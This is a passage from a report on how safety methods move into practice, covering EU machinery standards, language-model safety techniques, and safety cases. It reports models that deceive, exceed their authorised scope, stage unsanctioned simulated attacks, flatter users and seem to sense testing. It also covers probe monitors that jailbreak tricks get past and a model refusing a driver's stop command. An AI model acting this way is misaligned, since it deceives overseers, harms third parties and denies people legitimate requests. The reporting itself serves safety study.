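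The word "self-evolving" is ambiguous because many networks learn during development and stop learning before they are sold. It could be read to exclude these networks because they don't evolve, or to include them because machine learning produced their behaviour. The Commission's 2021 proposals would have covered AI-based safety functions in general. A device that detects people would probably need an outside assessment on either reading, because its maker may assess it alone only if harmonised standards fully cover it.

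A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. Before citing a standard, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the law, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Authorities must presume that a product following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A maker can comply another way but must then prove that its method meets those requirements.

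AI in machines also falls under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. To prevent overlap, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation in July 2026. The AI Act's requirements now apply to machines through the machines' own law, as they do for cars, trains and aircraft. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Until harmonised standards exist for those requirements, makers may use the harmonised standards for the AI Act.

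| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to listed uses, such as recruitment (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | They apply to AI in regulated products (originally August 2027), and the equivalent rules for machines must apply |

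The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety function. An AI system has one only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system intended only for automation, convenience or better performance doesn't count, even inside a regulated machine. If the mobile robot's maker describes the network as a route planner, and the scanner prevents the network's errors from hurting anyone, the high-risk rules probably won't apply to the network.

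### Standards that missed their dates

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for AI Act standards in May 2023. Their joint committee JTC 21 was supposed to deliver them by April 2025. In 2025 the Commission moved the deadline to August 2026, when many of the requirements were due to apply. By the time of this change, the committee expected its first standards only in the second half of 2026.

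*Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a presentation to national officials, gives the committee's three reasons. The standards were technically complex and the first of their kind. Participants came from more than 20 countries and represented many interests, so agreement took time. Many of the experts were new to writing standards. The aviation committee, with its 1,800 comments, had similar trouble.

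CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the organisations took in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that the national members approved in the public consultation would skip the final vote, and the committee would deal with comments in the next edition. This saves months, but the first edition may contain errors that commenters have already reported.

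The committee's first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in 2026. The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). That was 41 months after the original request. In July, the standards on risk management, datasets, cybersecurity and the testing of computer vision were still drafts. A robot maker could therefore use a harmonised standard for quality management but not for testing its neural network. As of August, no harmonised standard under the Machinery Regulation dealt with AI either, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a French report on workplace safety.

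Faster drafting has also made it more important to know who writes the standards. In November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

### Has anyone certified a learned safety function?

EUROGIP gives anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect humans as examples of AI that affects a machine's safety. But neither EUROGIP nor the two ExamAI publications name a certified machine in which a network performs the safety function. One may still exist, since makers don't have to publicise their certificates. Even a certificate for an "AI safety camera" might cover only the camera's electronics or a conventional distance measurement that runs alongside the network. It would be evidence that an assessor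 had accepted a learned component only if it covered the network's decision to stop the machine.

### Does the law create demand or arrive too early?

Supporters of early legislation can point out that few machine makers were interested in safety cases before anyone required evidence about AI. The AI Act gave the Commission a reason to request standards, and many new experts joined the committee. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers* argues from a trade union perspective that AI increasingly does what mechanical safeguards used to do, and that robust requirements are necessary because workers can die if it fails. The article criticises the decision to stop applying the AI Act directly to machines.

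Critics argue that a law without standards makes companies pay for uncertainty. EU lawmakers concede much of this, stating in the amending regulation that late standards and late preparations by national authorities made compliance a heavier burden than expected. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association that lobbied to end double assessments for machines, estimates in *AI omnibus* (2026) that the change will save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much and that the amendments merely gave Brussels more time.

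More time will help if the committee uses it to finish the technical standards. But between January 2027 and August 2028, assessors may have to judge learned safety functions under the Machinery Regulation with hardly any harmonised standards. Different assessors could easily reach different conclusions, as the ExamAI experts feared. The deadlines have also moved once already, so companies may wait to see whether they move again.

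The mobile robot example suggests that both sides overestimate the law's effect on research methods. The robot's maker can avoid most of the need for these methods by keeping the scanner, and uncertainty about the alternative makes the scanner more attractive. The law is more likely to create demand among makers of machines that can't rely on a simple protective stop, such as robots that work among cyclists in an open yard. Those makers need safety methods for networks regardless of the law, but having to convince an assessor gives them a reason to look beyond their own tests.

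Safety cases for machines with learned components have reached stage 3 through the German application rule. TR 5469 includes a range of technical methods as options, which puts them at stage 3 too. ExamAI's own outline is still at stage 1, because experts discussed it but Adler and Klaes report no trial on a real machine. The Machinery Regulation will require outside assessments from January 2027, but it doesn't require any of these methods, so none has reached stage 4.

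## Safety research inside language model companies

A company that sells a language model cannot leave safety to a separate device, as the maker of a factory robot can with a laser scanner, because almost the whole product is learned. The largest of these companies employ their own safety researchers, and some of the researchers' methods have gone from a paper into a product within a few years or even months.

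### Learning from human feedback

Nobody can write a complete rule for what makes a good answer, so learning from human feedback relies on people comparing examples instead. Paul Christiano of OpenAI, Jan Leike of DeepMind and their colleagues introduced the modern version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better clip in each pair. About 900 of these choices were enough to teach the robot a backflip.

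With a language model, people compare two answers to the same request. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If answer A scores two points more than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. The company then trains the language model to write answers with high scores. It also penalises answers that the original model would be very unlikely to give, because a model trained on the score alone tends to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly.

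OpenAI tried the method on language models in 2019. In January 2022 it made the resulting InstructGPT models the default for developers using its service, and ChatGPT followed in November. The first product came four years and seven months after the paper, while the fastest technologies in Redwine and Riddle's histories took 11 years to be ready to spread.

Customers liked the results of the method used to train InstructGPT, an advantage that most safety methods lack. OpenAI's evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A method that improved answers this much would probably have reached the market even if nobody had cared about safety.

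### Training on written principles

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (December 2022) replaced many of the human choices with written principles. The training has four steps:

1. The model answers a request that invites a harmful reply.
2. It criticises its own answer in the light of a principle, such as not helping anyone commit a crime, and rewrites it.
3. The company trains the model on the rewritten answers.
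4. The model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and a reward model learns from these comparisons.

Anthropic trained its assistant Claude with constitutional AI and launched it in March 2023, three months after the paper on the method. The method saves people the labour of reading thousands of harmful answers, and outsiders can read the principles it uses. But the model evaluates its own answers, so if it fails to detect harm when writing an answer, it may also fail to detect it when criticising that answer.

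In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a longer document that explains the reasons for them. In support of this approach, the research round-up *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june* describes evidence that teaching models why they should behave in a certain way, in varied contexts, helps the training carry over to new situations. At least some of the published evidence therefore appeared after the company started using the document.

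### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. One of their simplest tools is the probe, a small classifier that takes the numbers a network produces while it processes a text, multiplies them by learned weights and adds them up. A high total might mean, for example, that the text is about making a nerve agent. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio at the University of Montreal described probes in 2016.

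By January 2026, probes were in use as safeguards. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* (2026) compares papers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which arrived at much the same design. A probe that takes little compute checks all the traffic and passes suspicious cases to a language model for a closer look. If 100 of a million conversations are dangerous, and the probe catches 95 of them but flags 1% of the harmless ones, the language model has to read about 10,100 conversations, or about 1% of the traffic.

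A similar false alarm rate made the image detector in the background section unusable, because a car has to react within a fraction of a second. A chatbot can wait while a second model reads the conversation, which is probably much of the reason such monitors were first deployed on language models.

The probes have limits. Google DeepMind found that known tricks for getting around safeguards still worked more than 1% of the time against every method it tried. At a 1% success rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Both companies' systems look for misuse by people, and don't address models that pursue their own aims or the possibility that further training teaches a model to evade the probe.

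*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. The tool uses two copies of the model under study. One turns a set of internal numbers into a description, and the other reconstructs the numbers from that description. Training rewards the pair for reconstructions close to the originals. Valeo and the SMIRK team also used autoencoders, but theirs compressed images into numbers that people couldn't read.

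Anthropic used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In some cases, the tool's descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although it had not written this. That matters because a model that behaves well only during tests would pass them. But the tool's training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

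Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on interpretability tools. Anthropic's interpretability team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team previously sought mainly a full account of how neural networks work, but over the past year it has moved towards research that could help within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025).

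One reason for the change is that the easier way to monitor a model is becoming less effective. Companies have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

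| Method | Published | In a product | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | June 2017 | January 2022 | 4 years 7 months |
| Training on written principles | December 2022 | March 2023 | 3 months |
| Probes | October 2016 | By January 2026 | About 9 years |
| Descriptions of internal activity | May 2026 | By December 2026 | At most 7 months |

The probe is the only method in the table that came from a university, and it took the longest to reach a product. This is only weak evidence that university research is slower to do so, since there were no chatbots to protect in 2016.

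### Why the route is short

Safety researchers at language model companies often also build the product, so they can apply their findings without convincing a supplier or waiting for a committee. Anthropic, for example, says on its *Alignment* team's page that the team studies the risks of the company's models and also develops methods and datasets for training Claude.

People also carried these methods from one company to another. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on human feedback, left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, where he worked on InstructGPT, and later to Anthropic. The Impact Project found the same pattern in older software.

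In-house researchers also have full access to the model. Probing a network requires its internal activations, and changing its training requires its weights and a great deal of computing power. The Swedish car engineers in the background section couldn't even find out how their supplier's network worked.

American companies don't need anyone's approval to release a language model, unlike the makers of aircraft or of cars for the European market. A language model company can put a safety method into its product as soon as it thinks the method works, or release the product without it.

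### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, after The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*, adds that it did worse than the previous model in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done.

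These faults were closely connected to what made the model useful. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report in Japan Today, the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. A week earlier the company had also paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without permission.

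The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 was expensive. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that it came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He rejects the suspicion that it was a publicity stunt, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk about safety. Internal tests therefore seem to have stopped a commercially important release.

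In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users excessively. By the company's account, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the standard evaluations and a trial with users looked good. OpenAI had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This probably contributed to the problem, since people like being flattered and the training reinforces responses they rate highly.

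The comparison with the previous model is also a weak safety standard. The day OpenAI confirmed its decision, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, published tests of that model, GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. Jackson reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and sent malicious code to open-source projects. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

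OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for later versions while it worked on the faults, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but that no private company should be making such decisions, because a competitor may be less careful and governments have no way to stop a release. An authority would probably have to use many of the same tests, but it could repeat them and apply the same limit to every company.

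### Does research prevail over commercial pressure?

Current and former employees of these companies disagree about safety. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10% but considered current models low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI. Digital Market Reports quotes him as calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary.

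Robinson's criticism carries some weight because he knew how the company wrote its safety reports. But people satisfied with a company's culture don't resign over it, so resignations show only one side. Those who stay have salaries and shares to lose, so their judgement also calls for caution. Zvi Mowshowitz, who works at neither company, considers Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

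The resignations also matter because this route from research to product depends on safety researchers working where the product is built. In October Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of the probe, publicly urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. If many of them did, the companies would lose some of the people who develop these methods and argue for using them. Bengio's advice makes sense if the researchers mainly improve their employers' reputations, but is harmful if they regularly change what the companies release. The Astra decision is evidence that they sometimes change releases, but one case can't show how often this happens.

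Outsiders can hardly settle the question, because they see only the releases and a selection of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the world can't see what happens inside AI companies. It announces a plan to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, who would verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. This would be a real improvement, but the evaluators would be there at the company's invitation and, unlike a TÜV company, could not withhold a certificate.

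### A carmaker that buys the model

Some methods from these companies have reached the car industry, at least in written guidance. ISO/PAS 8800 has a few short sections on "value alignment", which roughly means that an AI system behaves in line with human values and does what people intend. The document suggests five kinds of measure: adversarial testing, an ethical framework, value specification, reward modelling and robustness testing. Reward modelling is the method from the 2017 paper, and value specification resembles Anthropic's written principles.

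A carmaker that buys access to a finished language model can hardly use reward modelling the way the developers do. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, by three researchers at the University of York and an engineer at Jaguar Land Rover, explains that reward modelling takes a lot of resources and generally happens at the company that develops the model. That leaves the carmaker with a simpler form of value specification, writing instructions into the prompt. One criticism quoted in the paper compares this to "a fox guarding the henhouse", and nobody has shown that it is enough for a safety-critical system.

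The carmaker could choose a model with public weights and retrain it. But the study cites 2023 research in which fine-tuning on apparently harmless data had unintended effects on a model's behaviour. Even slight retraining for the car could therefore undo some of the model's original safety training.

The York and Jaguar Land Rover team tested Talk2Drive, an open-source program for controlling a car by voice. A speech recogniser, Whisper, turns the driver's words into text. A language model then uses the text to select a small program that changes the car's speed or lane. The team spoke the commands into a laptop and did not move a real car. They gave each of four models 30 commands, ten each for a highway, an intersection and a car park.

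The table shows how long the models took, and how far a car travels in that time at 100 km/h:

| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 51 m on average, 128 m at worst |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 86 m on average, 126 m at worst |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 101 m on average, 145 m at worst |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (without speech recognition) | 105.1 s | 486 m on average, 2.9 km at worst |

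Even with the fastest model, the car would on average travel about its full braking distance before it began to react. Gemini was slowest because it reasons at length before it answers, which often improves a chatbot's answers but makes the model too slow to steer a car.

When the driver said "Stop here please" at the intersection, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request, while the other three models selected the stop program. The study treats the refusal as a value alignment problem. Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests. A chatbot that refuses too often is mostly annoying, but a car that refuses to stop can kill someone. The same training, in which the carmaker had no part, can therefore make a model safer in one product and more dangerous in another.

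Some errors began with the speech recogniser. When the driver said "Slow down and move to the right lane", the recogniser gave Claude an empty text, and Claude chose to change to the left lane. In another case Gemini received only the word "you" and happened to select the correct program, stopping the car. A simple check could have blocked any command based on an empty text.

The models chose the same program as Talk2Drive's own keyword rules in 57% to 70% of cases. Agreement with the rules is a poor measure of whether the models were right, since the rules respond to "Please speed up" by changing to the left lane. The 30 commands show that such failures are possible, but the team points out that the sample is too small to estimate how often they occur. Newer models have replaced all four, so the delays may also be different today.

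The strongest objection to the test is that a sensible engineer would not build the car this way. The car could pass the word "stop" straight to a conventional program, and a separate emergency braking system could monitor the road, as the scanner does on a factory robot. The language model would then handle only requests such as finding a parking space near the exit. But Talk2Drive's developers have tried their system in a real car, and the study reports that carmakers intend to build language models into automated driving. The test gives them a good reason to keep language models away from urgent decisions.

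The team also drew a safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation, with one branch for delays and one for value alignment. The value alignment branch requires the carmaker to choose a suitable model, evaluate it in the car and add guardrails. The team marked parts of both branches as incomplete. It could not say, for example, how a monitor would recognise that the model had misunderstood what the driver wanted.

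### Safety cases for language models

Since 2024 AI companies have also borrowed from safety engineering. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the AI Security Institute has published sketches of what such cases could include. One sketch is an argument that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks, and another is an argument that the developer's safeguards would contain a model even if it tried to cause harm.

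Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that much of the original safety case method was lost when it was applied to language models. (Shaun Feakins and Ibrahim Habli of York also worked on the study with Jaguar Land Rover.) Their main complaint is that most safety cases for language models begin when the model is finished, and justify its release on the grounds that tests found nothing too dangerous. In aviation, a safety case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the last aircraft leaves service. They write that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that tests such as firing birds at it are only one part of the evidence.

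Starting safety work earlier on a language model could mean removing dangerous chemistry from the training data, or deciding not to build a model whose reasoning nobody can read. In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor. For a safety case in the older sense, the company would also have to explain which training decisions caused this and what it changed as a result.

Feakins and colleagues also found mistakes in the arguments themselves. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument that the tests are sufficient. Under another proposal, reviewers would weigh the safety case against a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. The International AI Safety Report took up this idea, although Britain's Ministry of Defence had already reviewed and rejected risk cases.

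A safety case risks becoming paperwork, as the Nimrod's did. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised safety cases for language models because he thinks that they make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting this kind of evidence throughout development. They describe the ideal fairly, but the Nimrod's engineers were also supposed to follow it.

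Other researchers doubt that the older method of building safety cases fits language models at all. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers specify what an aircraft should do before they build it, but developers discover many of a language model's abilities after training. There is also often no agreed right answer to test against, so the safety case can argue only that the model is no worse than the system or people it replaces. Lee and colleagues propose templates for such arguments and apply them to an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders.

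Both papers are partly right. A developer can't list a model's abilities in advance, but it does choose the training data and the rewards, and it can explain those choices before training begins. The objection by Lee and colleagues is stronger for a company that buys the model. The buyer's safety case describes a particular version, which the supplier may replace without notice. A carmaker that doesn't know about the change can't carry out the re-approval that ISO/PAS 8800 requires. A contract that keeps the version unchanged would solve this, but the carmaker would miss later safety improvements.

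Learning from human feedback and training on written principles have reached stage 5, because they shaped language models now on sale. Monitors that read a model's internal activity are also at stage 5, but only as one of several safeguards. In the car industry, reward modelling and value specification are at stage 3, since ISO/PAS 8800 suggests them but no carmaker is publicly known to have used them to make a language model safe enough to control a car. Safety cases for language models have reached stage 3 through the companies' own frameworks, but no authority is known to have refused a language model because its developer lacked a safety case.
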